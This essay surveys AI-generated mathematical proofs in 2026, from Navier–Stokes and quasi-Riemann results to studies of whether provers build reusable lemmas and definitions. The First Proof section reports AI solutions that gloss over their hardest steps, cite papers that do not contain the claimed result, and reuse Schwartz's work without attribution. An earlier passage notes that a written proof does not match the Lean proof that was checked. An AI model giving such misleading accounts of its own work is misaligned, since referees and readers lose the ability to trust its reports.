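Zador compares Claude's approach to the brute force Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess, and he reports that many mathematicians call proofs like this sterile. The comparison with Deep Blue fits Alpöge's account poorly. His timeline starts on 6 October with a determinant modelled on Stepanov's method, and continues with attempts to find something in the integers that could replace repeated zeros. This resembles ordinary research, in which someone tries to adapt a plan from an easier problem. Even if the search was largely brute force, the proof it found could contain a good idea. Alpöge criticises the result for another reason. McBurnett reports that Alpöge thinks mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that any real difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb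 at the moment".

A human proof of the generalized hypothesis would be a useful comparison with the machine's, but nobody has one yet. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had not used AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models. Around ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean, according to McBurnett. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself, so the draft does not prove the generalized hypothesis.

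### Constructions and counterexamples

A single example can settle some problems. If a conjecture says that something is always true, one exception refutes it, but mathematicians may learn little from the exception. In September, Klainerman described the most striking AI results up to then as examples of this kind.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity of a fluid changes under pressure, friction and outside forces. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a flow that starts out smooth must always remain smooth. On 8 September, OpenAI announced an AI solution showing that it need not. With a suitable outside force, which the official problem allows, the speed of the fluid can become infinite in a finite time. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in the episode, as calling the solution "a Deep Blue–Kasparov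 moment".

Klainerman objected that the example teaches us little about real fluids. He has a point, because we can't learn how often ordinary flows lose smoothness from one built to do so. Mathematicians who expected a positive answer had hoped to find out what keeps fluids smooth. The example shows that no mechanism does this in every case, so there was no general principle to discover. It does not explain why flows in nature stay smooth, if they do.

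The outside force made the example look especially artificial, but two months later Alpöge and Buckmaster produced an example without it, again with heavy use of AI. Tao (2026) explains the strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The first step is to find, numerically, a flow that nearly repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and the second is to prove that an exact solution exists nearby.

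Without an outside force, the equations stay true if we halve all distances, double all speeds and divide all times by four. Suppose that a flow takes one second to turn into a copy of itself at half the size and twice the speed. The next copy takes a quarter of a second, the one after that a sixteenth, and so on. These times add up to 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds, by which time the speed has doubled infinitely often. A computer can find such a flow only approximately, so the second step must show that an exact one exists. An approximation can be enough to prove this kind of claim. For example, 1.41² is less than 2 and 1.42² is greater than 2, so some number between 1.41 and 1.42 has a square of exactly 2.

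Others can use this strategy for other equations, so the proof is not ad hoc. But Tao calls the strategy one of the expected paths to the result, which means mathematicians already had the method. They gained an example of it and the knowledge that it works on this problem.

OpenAI's solution with an outside force came with a written proof and a formal proof in Lean, but the two do not correspond, according to an October paper by Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen that Torres summarises. Lean accepted the formal proof, so the theorem is correct, but anyone who tries to learn from the written proof is studying a different argument from the one Lean checked.

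On the day the Riemann proof appeared, Tao ranked three new results by how well people had digested them. First was a readable paper, with a Lean version, showing that speeds can also become infinite in frictionless fluids. Second was the Navier–Stokes proof without an outside force, which is readable but still needs to be written up properly. The Riemann proof was last. Alpöge was an author of all three and used AI heavily for each, so the large differences in readability may reflect how much time people had spent on the writing, as well as the kind of mathematics involved.

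The second famous counterexample fits Klainerman's description less well. Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 2n pairs. Some other distances occur more often. Each such point has 12 neighbours at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², and 36 neighbours at distance 65. Shrinking the grid so that one of these distances becomes 1 gives about 6n or 18n pairs. Larger grids contain distances that occur even more often, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than these grids. His proposed limit was n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, where the exponent approaches 1 as n grows.

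In May an OpenAI model disproved this. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model used "unexpected, sophisticated ideas from algebraic number theory". The grid example suggests a connection between geometry and algebraic number theory. If we write the point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, the popular distances are the ones that can be factored in many ways, as in 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Algebraic number theory studies factorisation in larger number systems.

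The number theorist Arul Shankar said in OpenAI's own announcement, which would naturally include favourable comments, that the proof shows AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". But a method that carries ideas from one field into a seemingly unrelated one is already more than a trick by Asvin G.'s tests. A counterexample can therefore contain a reusable idea, and this one gives anyone who wants to build other extreme arrangements of points a new place to look for them.

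### Proofs with a new idea

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October, is both hard to read and original. A unique game is a list of constraints on variables that can each take one of k values. Each constraint links two variables so that the value of either one determines the other. Suppose the values are 0, 1 and 2, with addition and subtraction modulo 3, and the constraints are x − y = 1, y − z = 1 and x − z = 1. The first two imply that x − z = 2, so at most two of the three can hold together.

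It is easy to tell whether all the constraints in a game can hold at once. Choosing a value for one variable determines the values of the others, so one can try each value in turn and check for conflicts. But Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the problem becomes very hard if we allow a few violations. With enough possible values, it should be NP-hard to distinguish games in which 99 per cent of the constraints can hold together from games in which at most 1 per cent can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

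The conjecture has many consequences for approximation. For example, suppose we want to divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. An algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports her first reactions to the AI's version. She compared it to the work of "someone who's on psychedelics" and complained that much of it was unclear, but she also said that it contains a completely new construction. The construction is recursive and includes a new code, a way of writing information with enough redundancy to reveal errors. Proofs that approximation is hard often rely on such codes, so other researchers may be able to use this one.

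Her two reactions concern different things. Bad writing makes an idea hard to extract, but someone only has to extract it once. Gasarch agrees in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that most of the October papers were hard to read even for experts, and adds that his co-blogger Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. People may also have been getting close by their own methods. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

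The short Erdős proof needed no such rewriting. It concerns primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The primes form one, and so do the numbers with exactly two prime factors (4, 6, 9, 10, 14 and so on). Erdős proved in 1935 that the sum of 1/(a log a) over all members a of a primitive set, leaving out the number 1, never exceeds a fixed bound. Problem 1196 on the list of his problems is about how large this sum can be when all the members are large.

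People had worked on this problem for sixty years when Liam Price, an amateur, gave the statement to GPT-5.4 Pro with no further information, and the model produced a proof. Physics World reports that people had always started from Erdős's approach, which used probability theory, whereas the model's proof used a different approach and took less than a page. Jared Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician, called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's joke that God keeps a book of the most elegant proofs.

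This is strong evidence against the idea that AI systems always prove things by laborious calculation. It is weaker evidence that the proof is a source of abstractions, because an elegant argument can still apply to only one problem. The colouring argument for the mutilated chessboard, for example, is elegant but works only for certain tilings. Still, people can read a new route to an old problem in a few minutes and try it elsewhere. They may have missed this one because everyone had inherited the same starting point, and an outsider can find a different one without inventing a new concept.

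### A familiar method on a new problem

Some AI proofs are neither ad hoc nor new in method. One of ten results that OpenAI announced in the summer was a lower bound for the permanent, which is like the determinant of a matrix but without minus signs. For the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find determinants quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to compute permanents. OpenAI's model proved that computing an n × n permanent requires at least some constant times n² log log n additions and multiplications. The previous bound was of order n², the number of entries in the matrix. The extra factor, log log n, is only about 2.6 when n is a million.

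Aaronson wrote in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that this result excited him most. A commenter named Robert replied that the proof only applied a 1980s method by Walter Baur and Volker Strassen. He wrote that "we didn't learn any new ideas for proving circuit lower bounds", and that a good student project had gone to an AI company. Another commenter thought that applying known techniques to the permanent took real work, but that the argument could not lead to much stronger bounds because it applies equally well to some polynomials that are easy to compute.

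Aaronson asked why, if the step was so routine, the old bound had stood for decades. Perhaps few people had tried it, since Robert also mentions that the bound was weaker than ones already known for other polynomials. The proof itself is close to the opposite of ad hoc, because nearly all of it consists of general methods. Robert complained that it added nothing to them. If many AI proofs are like this, mathematicians will have plenty of usable arguments but no new abstractions.

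Much stronger bounds came three months later, by different methods. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that computing the permanent takes more than any polynomial number of additions and multiplications. This settles VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s. It is too soon to know whether the ideas in those proofs will be useful elsewhere.

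### Which proofs become famous

The cases above probably make AI proofs look more inventive than they usually are, because they are famous results, and a surprising idea is one of the things that makes a result famous. Experts also study famous results closely, while a dull but correct proof of an obscure statement may never get a careful reader.

The results OpenAI released in October do not fit Klainerman's description of AI results as particular examples, though that description may have been fair in September. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and released papers on 372 of them. The papers completely settle 63 per cent of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27 per cent. Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21 per cent, are counterexamples.

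Still, a general theorem can have an ad hoc proof, so these percentages do not measure how many of the proofs contain anything reusable. Even a celebrated theorem can have a proof with little new in it. One of the October papers proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues call the result unprecedented, but suggest that its main novelty is making two existing methods work together.

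The 372 problems are also a selected group, because the model failed on more than nine out of ten that it tried. It may have solved mostly problems that existing concepts were enough to solve, in which case we can learn little from its proofs about how an AI would deal with a problem that needs a new concept. The selection also differs by subject. Thomas Bloom, who tracks solutions to Erdős's problems, told Physics World in May that, as far as he knew, AI had not done anything interesting in category theory, one of the most abstract parts of mathematics. A fairer test would be to choose proofs from the October release at random and ask specialists which steps they could use elsewhere.

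## Do AI systems form and reuse their own lemmas and definitions?

AI systems now write their own lemmas and definitions in most long formal proofs, but they seldom design them for use in other proofs. This seems partly due to how developers train and run the systems, since some provers built to reuse lemmas do so often. Most of this evidence comes from large collections of ordinary proofs, so the objection that famous proofs are unusually inventive applies less to it.

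### Proving Euclid again

Euclid's *Elements* derives 465 propositions from 5 postulates, 5 common notions (such as "things equal to the same thing are equal to each other") and 132 definitions. Li, Zhou and colleagues had AI models prove all 465 again for *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026). For each proposition, a model received the statement and a list of the postulates, common notions, definitions and earlier propositions it could cite, but not Euclid's proof. It had to write a proof and record everything it used. Claude Opus 4.6 worked through all the propositions three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did so once each. The paper compares these records with the references in Thomas Heath's standard English translation.

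They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of items that two proofs both cite divided by the number that at least one of them cites. If one proof cites propositions 4, 5 and 8 and another cites 5, 8, 13 and 16, they share two items out of five, so the similarity is 0.4. The average was about 0.68 between two Opus runs and 0.37 between an Opus run and Heath. Different models also resembled each other more than they resembled Heath, so the pattern was not limited to runs of the same model.

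The AI proofs relied more on the foundations of the book than Heath's did. About 40 per cent of Opus's citations went to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13 per cent of Heath's. The AI proofs also cited more in total. Heath's text has 1,889 links between a proposition and an item its proof cites, while Opus's runs have about 3,575 on average and the other two models have more than 4,900 each. Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up".

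Proposition 5.18 is an extreme case because the two proofs share no citations. In modern terms, it states that if a : b = c : d, then (a + b) : b = (c + d) : d. For example, 2 : 1 = 6 : 3, so 3 : 1 = 9 : 3. Euclid argues by contradiction from three earlier propositions about ratios. The AI proof uses his definition, under which a : b = c : d if, for all whole numbers m and n, ma is greater than, equal to or less than nb exactly when mc is greater than, equal to or less than nd. A direct check from this definition is short. When n is greater than m, subtracting mb from both m(a + b) and nb leaves ma and (n − m)b. By the definition, mc and (n − m)d compare in the same way, and adding md to both shows that m(c + d) and nd do too. When n is not greater than m, m(a + b) is larger than nb, and m(c + d) is larger than nd.

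The direct proof is arguably better than Euclid's because it doesn't need his unproved assumption that any three magnitudes have a fourth in proportion to them. His definition of equal ratios is also one of the best abstractions in the book. So a proof that cites many definitions may be making good use of concepts, even though the study counts those citations as foundational.

### Same route, more citations

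The AI proofs cited earlier propositions more often than Heath's text does, even though those propositions made up a smaller share of their citations. Heath's text has about 1,640 links to earlier propositions, Opus's runs have about 2,100, Fable 5.1's have more than 2,900, and GPT-6 Astra's have more than 2,500. The share fell because citations to foundations increased by a much larger proportion. Some of that increase must come from the instructions, which required the models to record everything they used, while Heath leaves much of it implicit.

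Li and colleagues used a separate AI judge to decide whether each proof followed the same route as Heath's. For Fable 5.1, 28 proofs had exactly the same citations as Heath's, 403 followed his route at a different level of detail, and 34 took a different route. For GPT-6 Astra, the numbers were 9, 295 and 161. Most AI proofs therefore followed the human argument. Opus, which is older than both models, took a different route in about 126 propositions per run, more than Fable but fewer than Astra. Two of the researchers checked 18 of Opus's different routes and agreed with the judge about all of them, though they found four borderline. They did not check a sample of the proofs that the judge had matched to Heath's route.

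When Opus took a different route from Heath, almost half of the items that only its proof cited were ones that Heath's own references depend on. Opus had often rebuilt something from earlier material when it could have used a finished theorem. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions made almost no difference. This is the study's best evidence that models underuse existing abstractions, and it might matter more in harder subjects, because Opus's routes differed more often where Heath's proofs were long.

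However, the experiment could not show whether the models form abstractions of their own. Nobody asked them to invent definitions, and each proposition was given in a fresh session, so a model could not reuse a lemma it had devised for an earlier proposition. The *Elements* is also among the most familiar texts in mathematics, and its propositions are already in an order that makes each one fairly easy to prove.

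### Twenty thousand lemmas, one reuse

Well before 2026, researchers had tried to build systems that keep their own lemmas, an approach called "library learning". The best-known early attempt was LEGO-Prover. One part of it wrote proofs and requests for lemmas that might help, while another part proved lemmas, adapted them to new problems and stored them in a shared library. Its developers reported better results on miniF2F, a collection of competition-style problems, and credited the library for the improvement.

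Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked LEGO-Prover's logs for lemma reuse. The system had learned more than 20,000 lemmas and supplied 1,233 of them to the model in successful attempts, but exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. They then gave each problem its own library, so that lemmas could not pass between problems. On a sample of 12 problems, the system solved only one fewer. The system had probably improved by breaking problems into steps and retrying the steps that failed.

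A second paper, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), ran LEGO-Prover with newer models and compared it with a simpler method. With GPT-4o on a fifth of the test problems, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3 per cent and the simpler method solved 23.1 per cent with the same number of attempts. But each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much. With equal budgets, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8 per cent, so its advantage almost disappeared.

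These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than today's. The choice of problems may also have mattered. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggested that the problems in their tests might have too little in common for a library to help, and a later experiment supports this. *ProofEvolve* (2026) describes a prover tested on artificial theorems, each built from lemmas that earlier ones establish. The prover solved 19.8 per cent of them when it could keep its library between theorems, and 7.3 per cent when it started each theorem with an empty library. On ordinary competition-style theorems, a library of 5,546 earlier proofs raised the success rate only from 49.5 to 53.4 per cent.

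### Provers that do reuse lemmas

*DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, April 2026) describes a system that alternates between two phases. In the first, it tries to prove a set of training theorems and breaks the hard ones into smaller statements. In the second, it groups similar statements, asks a language model for a general lemma that covers each group, proves the lemma, and discards lemmas it has rarely used. On new problems in inequalities, number theory and combinatorics, the system used an average of 58 per cent of the lemmas it had learned, and they appeared in 71 per cent of its successful proofs.

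DreamProver's performance depended heavily on which lemmas it kept. On 154 inequality problems, it solved 104 with its full method and 55 with no library. When it went through the two phases only once, it solved 76. With a single pass and no grouping step, it solved 53, slightly fewer than with no library, because the useful lemmas were hard to find among so many others.

DreamProver is good evidence that a machine can recognise which lemmas are broadly useful. It is weaker evidence that machines will give people new concepts, because Zhang and colleagues say the lemmas it finds are typically well-known theorems.

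General-purpose models also write their own lemmas and definitions without any special library. *AutoformBench* (2026) examined GPT-6 Astra's formal solutions to 281 tasks in advanced mathematics. About 93 per cent relied on lemmas the model had added, and 73 per cent on new definitions. The median solution used 20 added lemmas and three added definitions, not counting code left over from failed attempts. A model that only worked straight through each proof would not produce this much structure. But these figures show only that the lemmas helped within a single task, and many of the definitions may be known concepts that Mathlib lacks.

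A good library helps AI systems too. In *GenLimitLib* (2026), a model produced valid proofs in 48 of 100 attempts without a curated library of formal results and in 79 with it. The cost per valid proof fell from $2.76 to $1.95. In one of the five tasks, the model failed all 20 attempts without the library and succeeded in all 20 with it. AI companies therefore have a practical reason to want reusable lemmas, whether or not they care about human understanding.

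### 200,000 lines with no interface

A library is useful to others if they can apply its results without knowing the details behind them. In Mathlib, for example, a real number is built from a sequence of fractions that get closer and closer together. Only a few files rely on this construction, because Mathlib also proves the basic rules of arithmetic for real numbers, and later proofs cite only those rules. Programmers call such a set of definitions and rules an interface.

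Early in 2026 the company Math Inc. used AI to write a 200,000-line Lean proof of Viazovska's sphere packing results in dimensions 8 and 24. Bessis writes that the proof has no interface that people can make sense of. A group of Mathlib contributors had spent years on the same task, partly to create definitions that others could use. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls the missing work "canonization", which means turning a one-off formal proof into general code that fits with the rest of the library. He adds that this often changes the definitions and sometimes the theorem. Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into a layer that people understand and a layer of correct but unintelligible results, which he calls "Mathslop".

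Math Inc.'s code translated a proof that people had already written and understood, so it did not deprive anyone of Viazovska's ideas. The loss was in the formal library. The loss would be more serious if the first proof of a result like the Riemann hypothesis were written in code.

In a smaller project, described in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) had Claude Code write a formal proof of Grothendieck's theorem that a certain kind of space has no cohomology above its dimension. The agent followed a textbook proof and finished about 5,000 lines in nine days of work. An expert reviewer considered only one of its 62 definitions well designed. One of the others gave a new name to the statement "n is less than the dimension of X", which is already short and which Lean's automatic tools handle better without the new name. Another defined a useful construction only for the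 special case the proof needed, so anyone who wants the general version would have to start again.

After a week of review, agents spent about two weeks on revisions. They generalised theorems when the reviewer had named a specific change, but rarely found such changes themselves, and the definitions did not noticeably improve. When the reviewer asked for an interface for cohomology, the agent added a new lemma each time a later proof needed one, until the file had almost 800 lines. The agent did much better with dimension, a simpler concept. This evidence comes from one project, which used models from the spring of 2026 and had one reviewer, who was also an author of the paper. Still, it suggests that definitions, which Bessis and Scholze value most, are harder for AI systems than lemmas.

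### Whole libraries compared

Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, measured the same differences at a much larger scale. They compared three libraries that people review line by line (Mathlib and two smaller ones) with four that AI systems wrote with little such review. An inline claim is a fact proved inside a longer proof, where no other proof can cite it. A private entry is one that other files cannot use.

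| Library | Written by | Inline claims per theorem | Share of text in entries with exactly one use | Private entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | people | 0.21 | 31% | 1.1% |
| CSLib | people | 0.31 | 36% | 4.1% |
| PhysLib | people | 0.64 | 43% | 3.4% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 0.81 | 37% | 17.2% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 42% | 14.0% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 51% | 18.7% |
| Atlas | AI | 3.22 | 61% | 37.1% |

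The AI libraries have more inline claims and many more private entries than the human libraries. In Atlas and CSLib Frontier, more than half of the text is in entries that the library uses exactly once, often in a chain of lemmas leading to a single result. FormalFrontier and Tau Ceti, however, are within the human range on this measure.

The purpose of the proofs may explain some of the difference. Mathlib's community keeps a separate collection of one-off proofs, which has 0.89 inline claims per theorem, the same as Tau Ceti. People who only want to prove one theorem apparently write somewhat like AI systems. But only 3.3 per cent of the entries in that collection are private, so purpose does not explain why the AI libraries make so much of their work unavailable to other files. Mathlib has also had years of revision, unlike the newer libraries.

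*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares AI proofs of open problems, from 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects, with proofs in Mathlib. Aryal estimated how much shorter each proof could be if it proved every repeated piece once and then cited it. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31 per cent of the possible reduction in length, and Mathlib's 73 per cent. Among proofs that call no automation (programs that fill in routine steps), the figures were 55 and 86 per cent. In 40 per cent of OpenAI's proofs, removing the intermediate claims and writing out their content where needed would make the proof shorter, compared with 13 per cent in Mathlib.

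These measurements give limited support to the first step of the claim about AI. AI systems divide their proofs into many pieces but miss many chances to make those pieces reusable. However, formal code is an imperfect guide to the underlying mathematics, since a proof can rest on a good idea and still be repetitive in Lean.

### Reorganising the code

AI systems can do some of the work of reorganising existing proofs into reusable lemmas. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proof-Refactor* that provers produce few reusable parts because training usually rewards a proof only for passing the checker. Their system takes a finished proof, extracts fragments, groups similar ones, designs a more general lemma for each group, and rewrites the proof to use the new lemmas.

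A simple case is the proof that s ∩ t = t ∩ s, where s ∩ t is the set of things that belong to both s and t. The original proof shows that anything in s ∩ t is in t ∩ s, then repeats the same steps in the other direction. A single lemma about any two sets would cover both halves. On 96 AI proofs of university competition problems, the system achieved an average quality score of 4.19, compared with 3.75 for an ordinary refactoring tool. An AI judge gave the scores, and it agreed with human reviewers about which version was better in 75 per cent of the cases they checked.

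This answers Bessis, but so far only in part. Removing repetition from a proof of a few hundred lines is much easier than finding the right definitions for one of 200,000 lines. Shortening a proof, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis code, is not enough either. Fu and colleagues warn that rewarding short proofs can encourage compressed code over meaningful lemmas.

Mathematicians can also supervise the work from the start. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026) describes a Lean library in functional analysis that language models helped to write while a mathematician supervised the definitions and organisation. The paper describes the code as not as good as that of purely human-written libraries, but clean and practical for researchers. Other projects try to fill gaps in libraries that people have already built. The system in *MathlibLemma* (2026) looks for "folklore" lemmas, small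 facts that mathematicians take for granted but that Mathlib does not contain.

### Rewarding better concepts

If the training reward is part of the problem, developers could change it. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) tested whether language models can recognise the qualities that Mathlib's reviewers look for. The test used 218 theorems and definitions for which reviewers had sent back one version and later accepted another. The best of six models scored the accepted version higher in 80.8 per cent of cases and the worst did so in 63.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In one case, the first version rebuilt a result already in Mathlib, and the accepted version cited it in a single line.

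Caldwell proposes using such scores as a reward in training. The scores are not yet reliable enough to use without care, because repeating the test changed between a fifth and nearly half of a model's verdicts. A system trained this way would also learn to write what today's reviewers accept. That should produce better lemmas, but reviewers' past decisions may be a poor guide to an unfamiliar concept.

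Some researchers want to reward new concepts directly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* lists ten criteria for an AI system that could discover mathematics by itself. Among other things, the system should propose new definitions as well as theorems, select the few most interesting, explain the choice, and add them to its knowledge before starting again. One way to rank a definition would be by how much it shortens other proofs. The essay cites earlier experiments, including Minimo and Fermat. In Minimo, an agent starts from axioms and learns by posing conjectures that are hard for it but still provable. Fermat searches for ways to score how interesting a new concept is.

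Rewarding a system for shorter proofs would address the waste that Aryal measured, because the system would gain by proving a repeated piece only once. It would help less with the faults that Ilin and Nugent found, because the agent's narrow definitions were adequate for the proof in front of it and would cause problems only when someone tried to prove something else. To reward good definitions, developers would have to test them on theorems that the system had not seen when it wrote them, as Zhang and colleagues did with DreamProver's lemmas. Even then, the test would cover only problems that someone had already thought to pose. In July, *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose authors include Tao, still listed generating conjectures and concepts among five priorities for future work.

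## Can mathematicians turn a machine's proof into theory afterwards?

AI systems write most of their lemmas for a single use, so anyone who wants a general method from a machine's proof usually has to extract it. Mathematicians have started doing this. For a few famous results, specialists explained the new proof, shortened it or applied its method elsewhere within weeks, sometimes days. But unread proofs far outnumber the specialists who could read them.

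### Five stages

Tao derives five stages of problem solving by asking what would go wrong if mathematicians only wanted as many solutions as possible. Many of the solutions would be wrong, so after someone generates a proof, someone has to verify it. A proof can be verified without anyone being able to explain it, so the third stage is exposition. The fourth is publication, in which referees and other mathematicians decide whether to accept the result and use it. The last is canonicalization, in which mathematicians rework the result to fit it into the standard theory and the textbooks.

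AI already helps a great deal with generation and verification, and Tao expects it to get better at exposition. Acceptance, however, depends on other people choosing to use a result, which authors can encourage, for example by describing their false starts, but can't force. Canonicalization requires even wider agreement, so Tao considers it the slowest stage and the hardest to automate. His argument is convincing about the agreement itself, which a program can't give on a community's behalf, but less so about the work that leads up to it. A program could propose the general statement and the shorter proof that the community then discusses.

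Tao also has practical reasons to care about the last stage. The Simons Foundation's report on his lecture, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, quotes him as saying that engineers and physicists want textbooks and will not dig through the latest journals. AI systems depend on textbooks too, since they learned mathematics from theories that people had spent centuries organizing.

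He predicts "proof indigestion" at every stage. AI systems will produce proofs faster than anyone can verify them, and verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up readably. Readable papers will overwhelm the volunteers who referee them, and even the published ones will be too numerous to work into a definitive theory. In August, the website that tracks Erdős's problems already had dozens of AI proofs, many of which no expert had offered to vouch for. Some of the people who submitted them said they were not qualified to vouch for them either. Formal proofs in Lean can reduce the backlog at the verification stage, but more proofs then pile up at the later stages.

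### What a smooth text leaves out

Tao complains that AI systems write at length about trivial steps and pass quickly over the new ones. He also thinks a proof can be too polished. In a paper written by a person, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows where the author struggled, and the reader knows to slow down there. Tao calls this "natural friction". He reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered with frustrated notes when he was young, and says that fighting through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought. Few readers are that persistent, so a difficult text also has drawbacks. But if every step reads equally smoothly, readers can't easily tell which one contains an idea worth reusing.

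Referees for the First Proof project, which tests AI systems on problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not published, noticed a similar fault. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report that 30 specialists graded 39 solutions by four systems to ten research problems. For seven of the problems, at least one solution passed, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. But the solutions tended to give routine steps in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest ones. Some justified a key claim by "standard arguments" or by citing papers that do not contain it.

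The AI solutions also sometimes obscured where an idea came from. Three systems solved a problem related to paper Möbius bands by adapting Richard Schwartz's published proof of a similar theorem. Several solutions reused his terminology and even his letter labels without citing him. A reader who doesn't know his paper would have trouble connecting such a solution to existing theory, and making that connection is a large part of digesting a proof.

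The seven passes mainly measure correctness. Referees commented on the exposition, but the organisers told them to give any correct and comprehensible solution at least "minor revisions", however badly written. The third batch, released on 14 October, scored exposition separately. Jiang and colleagues report that the best of five systems passed nine of the ten problems for correctness but received full marks for exposition on only four. For problems of this size, whose human solutions are at most twelve pages long, correctness is no longer the main obstacle. After the second batch, the Fields medalist Martin Hairer said that it takes a lot of effort to convince oneself that an AI proof is right, because the AI "doesn't write in an honest way" (quoted in Johnson 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*).

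### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

Under the Riemann hypothesis, every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part ½. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, as *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains, is the weaker claim that no zero has real part greater than some fixed number θ less than 1. Until this autumn, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof with θ = 7/8 and a second proof with θ = 11/12.

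The smaller θ is, the more evenly the primes must be distributed. The number of primes up to x differs from the standard estimate by at most about x^θ, ignoring logarithmic factors. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes up to 10²⁴, and the error is at most about 10²¹ if θ = 7/8 and about 10¹² if θ = ½. The second bound is much smaller, but the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

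The proof concerns the Möbius function μ(n), which is 0 if some prime divides n more than once. Otherwise it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Its values from 1 to 10 are 1, −1, −1, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0 and 1, which add up to −1. If the sum of the first x values never grows much faster than x^θ, the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than θ.

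Nobody knew how to bound this sum directly. According to *What the Machine Invented*, the AI multiplied the terms by residue symbols. The easiest to understand are quadratic symbols, which show whether a number is a square. Modulo 5, the numbers 1 and 4 are squares and have symbol +1, while 2 and 3 are not and have symbol −1. The AI used sextic symbols, which do the same for sixth powers, with six possible values. The proof treats a whole family of these sums together.

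Poisson summation then introduces Gauss sums, which are sums of waves weighted by residue symbols. For the quadratic symbol modulo 5, the Gauss sum is 2 cos 72° − 2 cos 144°, which equals √5. In the AI's proof, the Möbius function combines with the Gauss sums to leave cubic Gauss sums, which have hidden symmetries that Tomio Kubota and Samuel Patterson studied decades ago. These symmetries turn the problem about sextic symbols into one about quadratic symbols. Mathematicians already knew that the terms in the quadratic problem largely cancel on average.

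Each of these steps already existed, but nobody had combined them. Alexander Dunn, who had developed some of the techniques with Radziwiłł, called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* describes how it connects to his work. According to Quanta Magazine, number theorists had long expected that a proof would need new concepts. This one gave them none, but they learned from it that the old concepts were stronger than they had thought.

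Others soon modified the proof. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) appeared on 12 October, and *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) followed within days. Together they lowered θ from 0.875 to 0.8748867. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) extended the result to relatives of the zeta function. Lowering θ by about 0.0001 shows that people can work with the proof, but it adds little to anyone's understanding.

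*Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)* (2026) is more useful, although its result is much weaker. OpenAI's two proofs relied on special features of a number system built from √−3. The new proof uses one built from √−1, with quartic Gauss sums in place of cubic ones. It gives only θ = 599/600, but it is shorter and more readable, partly because it replaces a derivation in the original with a published estimate. It also shows that the method does not depend on the number system in which the AI found it. Canonicalization requires finding the natural generality of a result, which starts with variations like this one.

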